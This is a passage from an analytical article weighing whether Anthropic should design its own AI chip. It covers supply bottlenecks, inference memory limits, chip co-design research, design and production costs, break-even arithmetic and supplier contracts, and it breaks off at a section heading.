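**Electric power.** A gigawatt of compute needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, plus a grid connection, permits and cooling. Epoch AI points out that an empty plot of land is no substitute for a site that has all of these. It traces $15.2 billion in loans for five data centres, totalling 1.43 gigawatts, where the cloud company Fluidstack will house Anthropic's chips. Google partly guarantees Fluidstack's rent, much as Broadcom guarantees the TPU loans. Money wasn't the obstacle for these sites, and Epoch AI concludes that it probably won't be the next limit for the leading AI companies.

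It's hard to say which of the four is the tightest. Two months before Wei's remark, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's problem was a lack of powered buildings and that it had chips it couldn't plug in. Each man may have been right about his own company. The tightest limit also changes each time the industry removes one bottleneck and runs into the next.

### What a chip of its own would relieve

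If Anthropic designed its own chip and had TSMC make it, the world's supply of AI chips wouldn't grow, because a new design doesn't add a factory, a packaging line or a memory plant. Anthropic might get a larger share of that supply, because it could reserve production itself instead of waiting for Google or Amazon to pass some on. But it would be a new customer competing for production with Nvidia, which has placed huge orders for years.

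A different foundry would change this. Suppose the industry has enough foundry capacity for 100 chips, packaging for 80, memory for 90 and power for 120. It can put 80 chips into service. If Anthropic takes its design to an idle second foundry that can make and package another 30, the limits become 130, 110, 90 and 120. The industry can then put 90 chips into service, a gain of only 10, because there isn't enough memory for more.

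These numbers are invented, but the result depends on the order of the bottlenecks. If power were the tightest limit, the second foundry would add nothing. Samsung, the foundry that trade reports name for Anthropic's chip, has more spare capacity than TSMC and also makes HBM, so it could in principle help with three of the four bottlenecks. But its HBM is already part of the world's supply, so supplying Anthropic would leave less for other buyers such as Nvidia.

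A custom chip could also ease the memory and power limits if it did more work with the same memory and electricity. That depends on how well its designers can fit it to Claude. The chip might give Anthropic more bargaining power with its current suppliers, too.

None of this could ease the 2026 shortage. By the time an Anthropic chip is ready, much of the $900.9 billion of capacity should also be running, and the main bottleneck may have changed.

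### One model on four kinds of chip

When Anthropic expanded its partnership with Amazon in November 2024, it said its engineers were writing kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips. Kernels are small programs that directly control how a chip carries out a calculation, such as a matrix multiplication. Anthropic was also contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for Trainium, and working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design subsidiary, on future versions of the chip. So Anthropic had some say in a chip's design well before it had a chip team, though Amazon made the decisions.

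Less is public about Anthropic's work with Google. The best example comes from a post-mortem Anthropic published after some users received worse answers from Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs, one of which involved the compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for Google's TPUs.

To choose the next piece of text, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic's code did this with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler switched some steps to 32 bits because the TPU handles those faster. The two formats round differently. For example, 0.4002 and 0.4006 become the same number in the 16-bit format but stay distinct in the 32-bit one. As a result, two steps could give different results for which candidate was most likely, and the best candidate was sometimes left out of the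 selection.

Anthropic had added a workaround for this in 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had solved the problem, but the removal exposed a second fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely candidates. The method gave wrong results only for some batch sizes and settings, so the fault was very hard to reproduce. Anthropic switched to an exact method, accepted a small loss of speed and worked with Google's engineers on the compiler.

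The main drawback of using several kinds of chip is that engineers have to write and tune kernels for each one, then check that Claude gives equally good answers on all of them. In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that it can move work freely between kinds of chip. It credits software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and that took "years of significant investment to build", as quoted by Forlini. Anthropic says this software keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

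There's no public figure for what it costs Anthropic to support four kinds of chips. A chip of its own would be a fifth, and Anthropic would also have to provide the compiler and other basic software for it. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD now supply that software for their own chips.

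## What can a chip designed for one family of models do better?

A fifth kind of chip would be worth the extra work on kernels and a compiler only if it ran Claude better than the other four. An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider in August that the company would co-design its chip with its future models, as SiliconANGLE reported. Co-design means choosing the features of a chip together with those of the models that will run on it. The chip's engineers know which calculations to expect, and the model researchers know which calculations the chip will do efficiently.

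Anthropic doesn't publish how Claude is built, so the evidence on what co-design can achieve comes from other companies' models.

### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. According to a Google paper, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), arithmetic often limits prefill, while memory limits decode.

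The reason is the fetching problem from the matrix example. In prefill, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every token in the prompt. In decode, it has to fetch all the weights again for each token of the answer. AI companies therefore process many users' requests together as a batch, so each fetch serves all of them.

Suppose a chip can do 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and read 8 terabytes a second from its memory. This chip is invented, but its figures are close to those of Google's seventh-generation TPU. In the time it takes to read one byte, it can do 500 operations:

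$$\frac{4{,}000 \times 10^{12}}{8 \times 10^{12}} = 500$$

If each weight takes one byte, every request in the batch needs two operations per byte of weights, a multiplication and an addition. With a single request, the chip uses 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity. Arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 250 requests or, in prefill, with a single prompt of 250 tokens.

Now suppose the model has 100 gigabytes of active weights, meaning weights that at least one request in the batch uses. Each decode step produces one token per request, and the chip has to read all of these weights once per step:

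$$\frac{8{,}000\ \text{GB per second}}{100\ \text{GB}} = 80\ \text{steps per second}$$

No user can get more than 80 tokens a second from this chip, however many multipliers it has. With 250 requests, it generates 20,000 tokens a second in total. The total is the same with 500 requests, so each user gets 40 tokens a second.

Long contexts make this much worse. To avoid recalculating everything at each step, the chip stores some intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, or KV cache, and reads them back each time. All requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce this traffic. The cache's size per token depends on the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives about 70 kilobytes for the company's own model and 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B.

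Take 100 kilobytes per token and 30 requests with 100,000 tokens of context each. Every cache is then 10 gigabytes, and a step takes

$$\frac{100 + 30 \times 10}{8{,}000} = 0.05\ \text{seconds}$$

The speed falls from 80 steps a second to 20. With 250 such requests it would fall to about three, and the multipliers would still be idle most of the time. (This assumes a common design for the model's attention, the part that looks back at earlier tokens. DeepSeek's design does much more arithmetic per byte of cache.)

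No current chip could hold that much data by itself, so several would have to share the work. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia, add a term for this:

$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{arithmetic}},\ T_{\text{memory}}) + T_{\text{waiting}}$$

The last term is the time chips spend waiting for each other. For a batch of 32 requests, Davies and colleagues calculated about 42 operations per byte for Llama-3.1 405B and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. The chip in their model could do more than 560.

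The mixture-of-experts design used in many large models also keeps these numbers low. Some layers in these models consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This saves arithmetic but splits up the batch, as *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) points out. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. A batch of 250 requests gives each of the 256 experts only about eight tokens. Giving each of them 250 would take a batch of 8,000 requests.

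### Memory, arithmetic and the case for two chips

A designer would therefore want faster memory for decode and could accept fewer multipliers. In *Should You Split Decode?*, Hadidi (2026) modelled deployments of several possible future language models. Doubling the memory speed cut the time per token by 39–49%, while doubling the arithmetic capacity cut it by at most 1.8%. But prefill, which does need arithmetic capacity, used 38–85% of the power in these deployments when the system had to process every prompt from scratch.

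One solution is to run the two phases on different machines, which many companies already do, and to design a chip for each. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *SPAD*, tried this in simulation, starting from Nvidia's H100. When they cut the H100's memory speed by 40%, prefill took only 17% longer. When they removed half of its processor cores, decode took only 22% longer. They then designed two chips that leave out much of what each phase doesn't use:

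| | Prefill chip | Decode chip | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit matrix operations per second | 1,920 trillion | 540 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Memory | 64 GB, graphics-card type | 80 GB, HBM | 80 GB, HBM |
| Memory speed | 2.0 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s | 3.4 TB/s |
| Area of processor die | 784 mm² | 520 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Maximum power | 596 W | 507 W | 700 W |
| Prefill performance | 1.08 | 0.69 | 1 |
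| Decode performance | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues also simulated whole clusters using recorded requests from Microsoft. A coding assistant, with long prompts and very short answers, needed 18 prefill machines and 7 decode machines, while a chatbot needed 8 and 17. Compared with the best alternative, the hardware cost 41% less for coding and 19% less for the chatbot, and maximum power was 13% and 17% lower, respectively.

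These results are for chips that nobody has built, and the cost covers only processor dies and memory. The H100 is also several years old. Still, the prefill chip uses no HBM, one of the scarcest parts of an AI chip, and that advantage matters more in 2026 than it did when the paper came out.

Google made a similar but more cautious choice in April 2026, when it announced separate TPUs for training (8t) and for serving users (8i). Three months earlier, Ma and Patterson had written that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. According to the specifications in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), the 8t can do about 1,930 four-bit operations per byte of memory traffic and the 8i about 1,170. Google gave the 8i more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic but still left it plenty of arithmetic, presumably because it also has to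 handle prefill. Both chips can still do all kinds of AI work.

### Smaller numbers

Smaller number formats help with both memory and arithmetic. If the invented chip stored its 100 billion weights in 4 bits instead of 8, it would read 50 gigabytes per step and could do 160 steps a second.

A small format can make the model worse, because it can represent few different values. Suppose the only values available are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the chip has to store 100, 2, 3 and 1. It divides everything by 10 so that the largest number fits, and stores 10, 0, 0 and 0, losing the other three numbers because of one outlier. If the chip instead scales each pair separately, it still loses the 2, but it stores the second pair as 10 and 3 with a scale of 0.3, which gives back 3 and 0.9.

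This technique, microscaling, takes extra work because the chip must find and apply a scale for every small group. Amazon built circuits for it into Trainium3, as its chief architect, Ron Diamant, explained in a December 2025 talk (*AWS re:Invent 2025*, transcribed automatically by Kazuya). Diamant said that once the matrix multiplications ran faster, the chip spent more of its time on softmax, a step in attention that needs higher precision, leaving the multipliers idle. Amazon therefore added an instruction that runs softmax four times as fast.

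DeepSeek had to work with the chips it could buy. Zhao and colleagues devised an 8-bit format with logarithmic spacing that was more accurate than the usual 8-bit formats in tests on smaller models. They wanted to use it to compress the data that chips send each other. But Nvidia's GPUs had no circuit for the conversion, and doing it in software could add 50–100% overhead to the transfer, so they gave up on the idea. This is probably the clearest published case of a problem that a company could have fixed by designing its own chip.

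### On-chip memory and links

A chip can read data much faster from SRAM, the memory on the processor die, than from HBM, but SRAM takes up a lot of space. In Hadidi's comparison, Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 19 terabytes a second. A tray of eight Groq chips reads its SRAM at 1,200 terabytes a second but has only 4 gigabytes of it. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion one-byte weights, would need three of the GPUs or about 160 of the trays.

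Most designers therefore combine the two. Google tripled the SRAM on the 8i to 384 megabytes, which it says keeps "a model's active working set entirely on-chip" (Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*). That working set must be small or spread over many chips, because 384 megabytes holds the cache for only about 5,500 tokens of DeepSeek-V3.

Links between chips matter most for mixture-of-experts models. The experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel to its experts and back in every such layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this can slow a model down. Each chip handles 32 tokens, and each token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network link, this takes

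$$\frac{(1+2) \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{50\ \text{GB per second}} \approx 121\ \text{microseconds}$$

DeepSeek runs two half-batches in turn, so one can calculate while the other communicates, for a total of 242 microseconds per layer. With 61 layers, a token takes 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second. With links of 900 gigabytes a second, the limit rises to about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical and ignore most other delays, but the ratio between them shows how much a designer can gain from faster links without changing the multipliers.

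The messages are often so small that the delay on each link matters more than its capacity. In Google's older layout, a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips that wraps around at the edges, a message can need up to 16 hops (4 + 4 + 8). The 8i's layout needs at most seven. Google also replaced four units that look up entries in large tables, a common task in recommendation systems, with one unit that combines results from many chips. ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference that this unit sits next to the network hardware, so the data doesn't have to pass through HBM.

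DeepSeek's engineers had no such unit, so during training they had to set aside up to 20 of each GPU's processor cores to move data. They also changed the model to suit the network by limiting each token's experts to at most four of eight servers, so that each token crossed the slow links at most four times.

### Leaving things out

Leaving any feature off a chip saves area and power. The decode chip in *SPAD* is 36% smaller than the H100, mainly because it has fewer multipliers and smaller caches.

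A designer can go much further and build the weights into the circuit, so that the chip never has to fetch them. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that this could cut energy use by a factor of 50 to 100. The company Taalas has made such a chip for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It generates 16,960 tokens a second for one user, compared with 353 on Nvidia's B200, according to a table in *From LLM to Silicon* (2026). These figures show how much of a GPU's time and energy goes into keeping it general-purpose. But a new model would need a new chip. This would be a strange choice for a company that keeps replacing its models and whose models have far more than 8 billion weights.

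### How large are the gains on real chips?

Companies report large improvements for their newest chips. Gupta and Mugazambi say the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar than the previous TPU, and up to twice the performance per watt. Diamant says Trainium3 generated five times as many tokens per megawatt as Trainium2 when running an open model from OpenAI.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of co-design. A new generation usually has newer manufacturing technology and faster HBM, so it would have been better even if its designers had known nothing about language models. The simulations in *SPAD* isolate that effect better because they hold the manufacturing process constant. They suggest that fitting a chip to its workload saves tens of percent compared with a GPU, which is a lot for a company with Anthropic's compute bill but far less than a fivefold gain.

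In the Trainium talk, Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's inference work on Trainium, showed kernels for Claude that kept the matrix multipliers busy 60% of the time on Trainium2 and over 90% on Trainium3. These were selected kernels, so the percentages may be lower for Claude as a whole. If the figures are typical, there isn't much left to gain from keeping Trainium3's multipliers busier, though a chip with a different balance of parts could still be cheaper to run.

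Some of the largest gains came from changes to the model. DeepSeek's attention design cut the KV cache per token to about a seventh of Llama's. DeepSeek-V3 also has a small extra module that guesses one token ahead, and the main model checks the guess while it generates the next token. The guess is right 80–90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek achieved both on GPUs bought from Nvidia. Anthropic can do the model half of co-design without a chip of its own, and very likely does.

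### Models change faster than chips

A chip takes years to develop and then has to stay useful for several more, so Anthropic's chip designers would have to guess in 2026 what Claude will look like in 2030.

Some plausible changes in model design would make a specialized chip less suitable. Ma and Patterson mention diffusion models, which generate all the tokens of a text at once and then refine them. These models need more arithmetic without increasing the demands on memory, so a chip with few multipliers would suit them poorly. Guessing several tokens ahead also raises the amount of arithmetic per weight. With sparse attention, a model reads only the most relevant part of its cache but still has to store all of it, so it can use slower memory but needs the same capacity.

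Hadidi estimated how much performance is lost by committing to hardware early. He took the best hardware for one scenario and then changed the model, the context length, the hardware specifications or the goal. If the operator adjusted only the batch size, the system performed a median of 36% worse than the best hardware for the new scenario. If the operator could also change how the model was divided among the chips, and how many chips did each job, the loss was 9%. Software changes could therefore recover most of the loss, as long as the chips were flexible enough. Hadidi varied several things besides the model, so the 36% isn't an estimate of the loss from new models alone.

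Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they changed the model and the workload after choosing the machines. They still saved 11–43% of the hardware cost by moving prefill and decode chips to each other's jobs. They had planned for this by keeping more multipliers on the decode chip than decode needed.

Evidence also suggests that the need for fast memory will last. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) compared three recent models with different kinds of attention. In all of them, every stage of decode did far less arithmetic per byte than a GPU can. Designing a chip for memory speed is therefore less risky than building a circuit for this year's attention formula.

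Anthropic can also choose models that suit its chip, which a chip company like Nvidia can't do. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a model whose attention does 128 operations per byte of cache, to fit two chips that can do 156 and 175. DeepSeek's attention does 512, and the attention in Alibaba's Qwen3 does 32. *GQLA* (2026) instead describes an attention design that can run in two ways, so an operator can pick the one that suits the hardware.

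This could lead researchers to pass over a better model because it runs badly on the company's chip. Anthropic could reduce this risk by running such a model on TPUs or Trainium, which it has contracts for into the 2030s.

### The software takes years

Besides its compiler and kernels, a new chip needs tools for finding out why a program is slow. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2025) that building competitive chips takes years of development and iteration. He counted CUDA, the software Nvidia has built up for its GPUs, among the company's biggest advantages.

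Anthropic has seen the early stage of this process as a customer. An Amazon manager told Semafor that Amazon once lent Anthropic's researchers a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend, and that one of them found a flaw in the compiler before the weekend was over. The TPU compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 shows that such faults can turn up even after a decade of work on a chip's software.

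Anthropic's chip would only have to run its own models, so it wouldn't need software as broad as CUDA. Anthropic already has part of the software. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that on Trainium, Anthropic writes all of its own kernels and uses its own inference engine, the program that schedules and batches requests. Unlike the kernels, the engine could probably move to a new chip with moderate changes.

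### Existing chips already fit Claude fairly well

Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic already gets much of the benefit of co-design. SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium2 and that the chip was "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, but its judgement fits what Amazon and Anthropic have said about working together. By December 2025, according to the Trainium talk, nearly a million Trainium2 chips were serving most of Claude's traffic. Google designed its newest TPUs with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, whose models presumably have many of the same needs as Claude.

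The savings reported in *SPAD* probably overstate what Anthropic could gain, because Zhang and colleagues compared their chips with a general-purpose GPU. An Anthropic chip would have to beat the TPUs and Trainium chips on sale in 2028 or 2029, and there don't seem to be any public estimates of how it would compare with those.

Anthropic can't get a chip from Amazon or Google that suits Claude at the expense of their other customers. Amazon is trying to make Trainium attractive to many more developers, according to SemiAnalysis, and it has to weigh their wishes against Anthropic's. If Anthropic wanted a number format that only Claude used, or half the usual number of multipliers, Amazon would have good reason to refuse. To get chips that fit its future models, Anthropic would also have to describe those models years ahead to Amazon or Google, which are its competitors.

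## What does a chip programme cost, and when does it pay?

Cutting Anthropic's compute bill by even a tenth would save billions of dollars a year. But Anthropic would first have to spend several hundred million dollars designing a chip, and it would recover that money only if it made enough of them.

### One-off costs

Some costs are the same however many chips a company makes. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of the companies that sell chip design software, lists several of these costs. Companies that design chips spend $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer each year on software, licensed circuit blocks and verification. A set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs $40 million. A failed first version costs another $50 million to $100 million and delays the chip by 6 to 12 months.

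Here is what those prices imply for an invented team of 300 engineers who work for two years and cost $400,000 a year each:

| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Engineers (invented team and pay) | $240 million |
| Design software, licensed blocks, verification tools | $48–90 million |
| First set of masks | $40 million |
| One failed version | $50–100 million |
| Total | $378–470 million |

The total is close to the half a billion dollars that Reuters' industry sources gave, and more than half of it is staff pay. It leaves out small test chips, which companies use to try out circuits on a new process node. It also leaves out most of the system software and the emulators, large machines that mimic the chip so that programmers can start work before the chip exists. The emulators for one customer can cost $50 million. A design partner already has such equipment, and Broadcom's custom-chip group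 spends an estimated $200 million to $500 million a year on tools, licensed blocks and emulators. If Anthropic chose Broadcom, it would pay a share of these costs through Broadcom's fees.

The research firm IBS estimated a higher cost, $725 million for a fairly large 2 nm chip, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software accounts for $314 million of this and verification for $154 million, which leaves $257 million for everything else. But IBS assumed that the company starts with nothing and develops every part itself. Wong and colleagues note that, in practice, engineers write only 20–30% of a large chip's logic from scratch and reuse or license the rest.

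Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, also thinks IBS's estimates are too high. In 2018 IBS estimated that designing a 5 nm chip would cost $542.2 million. At that cost, only two or three such chips would exist. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) also gives the $725 million figure and attributes it to supply-chain sources, but the exact match suggests the figure came from IBS.

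Half a billion dollars to design a chip and up to a billion for a working system, including software, seem like reasonable round figures. These are costs per design, so a company that wants a new chip every year or two has to pay a large part of them again each time.

### Costs per chip

The best public breakdown of what an AI chip costs to make is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The B200 is a recent Nvidia GPU.

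| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | about $1,000 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Other components | about $500 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

The processor, which is the part Anthropic would design, is one of the cheapest items. It would cost more on a newer node. Epoch AI assumed $17,000 for one of the B200's wafers, while Tom's Hardware gives IBS's estimate for a 2 nm wafer as $30,000. About 64 dies of the B200's size fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, that is enough for 19 chips with two dies each:

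$$\frac{17{,}000}{19} \approx 895 \qquad \frac{30{,}000}{19} \approx 1{,}579$$

The newer wafer adds about $700 per chip, assuming the same die size and share of working dies. If memory prices doubled, that would add at least $2,900 per chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, and memory prices have risen sharply since.

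Packaging can also be expensive for a beginner. If a package fails, the dies and memory in it are lost. The $1,000 loss in the table corresponds to a success rate of roughly 80%. At 65%, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the loss would be about $2,000.

The design partner adds its own margin to each chip, but there don't seem to be public figures for it. Nvidia's margin is easier to estimate. The B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000, and Nvidia keeps about 80% of that before development and other costs. Anthropic could avoid Nvidia's margin with its own chip, but it already does so whenever it runs Claude on TPUs or Trainium.

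### How many chips are enough?

A chip programme breaks even when the savings on all its chips add up to the one-off cost:

$$\text{chips needed} = \frac{\text{one-off cost}}{\text{saving per chip}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the one-off cost is $500 million, a bought chip costs $20,000, and Anthropic's own chip costs $12,000 and does the same work. Each of its own chips saves $8,000, so Anthropic would need 62,500 of them to recover the one-off cost.

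If the chip does only 80% of the work, it replaces $16,000 worth of bought chips. The saving falls to $4,000, and the number of chips needed to break even doubles to 125,000. At 60% it replaces $12,000 worth, which leaves no saving, so Anthropic would never recover the one-off cost.

The cost of a delay is harder to work out because a design is only competitive for a few years. Suppose Anthropic can use 50,000 of its chips a year for three years before the design is out of date. If the first version fails, Anthropic loses $100 million and one of those years. Meanwhile, other companies may bring out better chips. If these do a quarter more work for the same money, work that used to cost $20,000 will cost $16,000.

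| Case (all numbers invented) | One-off cost | Saving per chip | Chips needed | Chips made | Gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As planned | $500 million | $8,000 | 62,500 | 150,000 | +$700 million |
| 80% of the work | $500 million | $4,000 | 125,000 | 150,000 | +$100 million |
| Double the one-off cost | $1,000 million | $8,000 | 125,000 | 150,000 | +$200 million |
| A year late | $600 million | $8,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | +$200 million |
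| A year late, and bought chips improve | $600 million | $4,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | −$200 million |

In this example, going $500 million over budget does less harm than being a year late while competing chips keep improving. The example also understates the weaker chip's disadvantage, because Anthropic would need 25% more units of a chip that does 80% of the work, and therefore more racks, links and probably electricity.

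Anthropic is large enough for these volumes to be realistic. Even 150,000 chips would be a modest addition to the nearly one million Trainium2 chips it was using in 2025. The required saving is also small, since 1.4% of the roughly $35 billion TPU order that Broadcom is backing is about $500 million.

### What is scarcer than money

Half a billion dollars is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in under five days. It is still not a trivial sum for a company that had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but if Anthropic can finance its compute commitments, it can also finance a chip design.

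According to Wong and colleagues, paying the foundry for priority saves only several weeks, which helps little with a project that takes two years or more.

Anthropic's team has 15 people, while Apple has more than 8,000 chip designers, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Hiring is hard because a third of the American chip workforce is over 55 and companies can't find enough verification engineers. Wong and colleagues also say that chips become about 50% more complex each year while engineers become only 20% more productive. If both figures are right, a new chip takes about 25% more work every year (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25). A design partner can supply many of the engineers, but its other customers want them too.

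**Foundry capacity.** TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm lines and its advanced packaging were all short of capacity in September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Chen's supply-chain sources said Nvidia and Apple still took most of the capacity, and Amazon's chip unit had recently obtained more at 3 nm. TSMC is expanding, but one new 3 nm factory won't start production until the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*).

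Anthropic's order would be small by comparison. At 19 chips per wafer, 125,000 chips take about 6,600 wafers. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) reports that TSMC expects to make 90,000 wafers a month on its 2 nm process by the end of 2026. At that rate, the order would take a little over two days' output. TSMC could fit it in, but would have to delay an established customer's order. Packaging may be harder to secure. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of TSMC-style advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced processor dies.

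**Memory.** The same four companies also took more than 90% of the HBM, which looks like the hardest item to secure. SK hynix told investors in October that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that signed long-term contracts cover a little more than half of SK hynix's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that the company is sold out through 2029 only if deals still under negotiation count. A new customer might therefore still secure supply, but it would have to be negotiating now.

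The other two makers have little memory left to sell. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027 and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory. Buyers typically get 60–70% of what they ask for and often pay a deposit, according to industry sources cited in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* (鲍).

Anthropic can afford a deposit, but it would have to commit to memory for 2028 or 2029 before it knew whether its chip worked, or even how much memory the final design would need. If the chip were late, Anthropic could probably pass the memory on to another buyer while the shortage lasted, but after that it could be stuck with expensive memory and no chips to put it in.

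### Bargaining with suppliers

A chip could pay for itself without going into production if Amazon or Google lowered their prices in response. There's no public evidence that this has happened, but companies use the same tactic when they buy chip design software. A customer announces that it is evaluating a rival's tools, and the current supplier offers a discount of 15–25%. The customer then usually accepts without finishing the evaluation, according to Kundojjala and colleagues.

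Salespeople have learned to treat an evaluation as a bluff unless the customer assigns engineers to it and provides real design data. By that standard, Anthropic's threat to design its own chips was weak in April, when the company reportedly had no team, and has become more credible since.

A discount much smaller than 15% would pay for a chip design. The price of the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031 can still change, and 1% off the lower estimate of $125 billion would save $1.25 billion, more than twice the cost of a design.

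But a software company can afford to give a discount, because another copy costs it almost nothing. Google has to pay for every TPU and, during a shortage, can easily find another customer for it. Anthropic also can't use its chip to renegotiate minimum payments it has already agreed to. The threat should therefore be worth most when supply has caught up with demand and Anthropic is negotiating new contracts.

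### Who would lose business?

**Amazon and Google** supply Anthropic, own shares in it and compete with it. If Anthropic built a successful chip, they would lose sales and face a cheaper Claude. Their shares in Anthropic would gain value if its costs fell, but this would make up for only a small part of the lost sales. For example, if a supplier owned 10% of Anthropic (an invented figure) and lost $100 of profit because Anthropic used its own chips, it would get back at most $10 through its shares. Amazon could rent the unused Trainium chips to other customers, so its loss would be small as long as compute stayed scarce.

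**Broadcom** supplies Anthropic's TPUs and guarantees much of the debt that pays for them. Campbell and Pau, writing for The Information, call the guarantee a gamble to increase demand for Broadcom's chips, by a company with much less money than Nvidia. If Anthropic bought fewer TPUs, Broadcom would lose sales, unless it was also the design partner for the new chip.

Broadcom is already helping Anthropic's rival OpenAI develop a custom chip. *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative* (Hsiao, 2026) described that project in June, along with Broadcom's expansion of computing capacity for Anthropic. Broadcom would have a lot to offer Anthropic, including the high-speed links it provides when it handles the rest of a chip's design. But a chip designed with Broadcom would make Anthropic less dependent on Google but no less dependent on Broadcom.

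**Nvidia** has the largest known margin, so Anthropic would probably save most by replacing GPUs. The GPUs are also the easiest to give up, because Anthropic will soon be able to end its SpaceXAI contracts at short notice. SpaceXAI would bear the first loss, since it already has the GPUs. Nvidia would lose sales only if SpaceXAI and other cloud companies then ordered fewer.

**Other design firms** have more to gain. Marvell and the Taiwanese company Alchip help Amazon develop Trainium, according to Epoch AI. Either could win Anthropic's business directly, but both could lose some Trainium work if Anthropic later used fewer of those chips.

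Analysts have said little about the size of these effects. In the DIGITIMES article *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, Liu (2026) thinks the project could change how orders are divided among design firms. The investment bank Macquarie sees a $40 billion opportunity for Broadcom in Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks*, but this figure concerns Anthropic's growing need for compute and is not a forecast of orders for Anthropic's own chip.

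### Do the existing contracts leave any room?

The break-even rule assumes that each new chip saves Anthropic the price of a bought one, which isn't true when the chip replaces capacity that Anthropic has already promised to pay for. Anthropic has a minimum commitment to Amazon that runs until 2036. If it moved work from Trainium to its own chip and fell below that minimum, the new chip would cost $12,000 and save nothing.

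Anthropic's own chips therefore save money only on work beyond these commitments. Suppose it needs the equivalent of a million chips in 2029 and has committed to 900,000. It can then use 100,000 of its own, which is enough to break even in the original example but not if the chip does 80% of the work. If demand turns out 10% lower, the commitments cover all of it.

Memory contracts tighten the limit further. Memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to long-term deals, usually for three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). A deal signed in 2026 could last until 2031. If Anthropic's chip arrives in 2028 or 2029, it might get only small volumes of memory before the end of the decade.

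This is a serious objection, but Anthropic has more flexibility than its total commitments suggest. It can end some of the agreements early, and it still buys much of its compute under expensive short-term contracts. If it relies on such contracts in 2029, its own chips could replace the most expensive compute first, saving more per chip than if they replaced compute bought at long-term prices.

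## What has Anthropic done since the report?

Anthropic decided to design a chip despite its long-term contracts for other companies' chips. The first visible step came in June 2026, when it hired an engineer from OpenAI. It made the decision public on 5 August, just under four months after the Reuters report.

### Clive Chan and the start of the work

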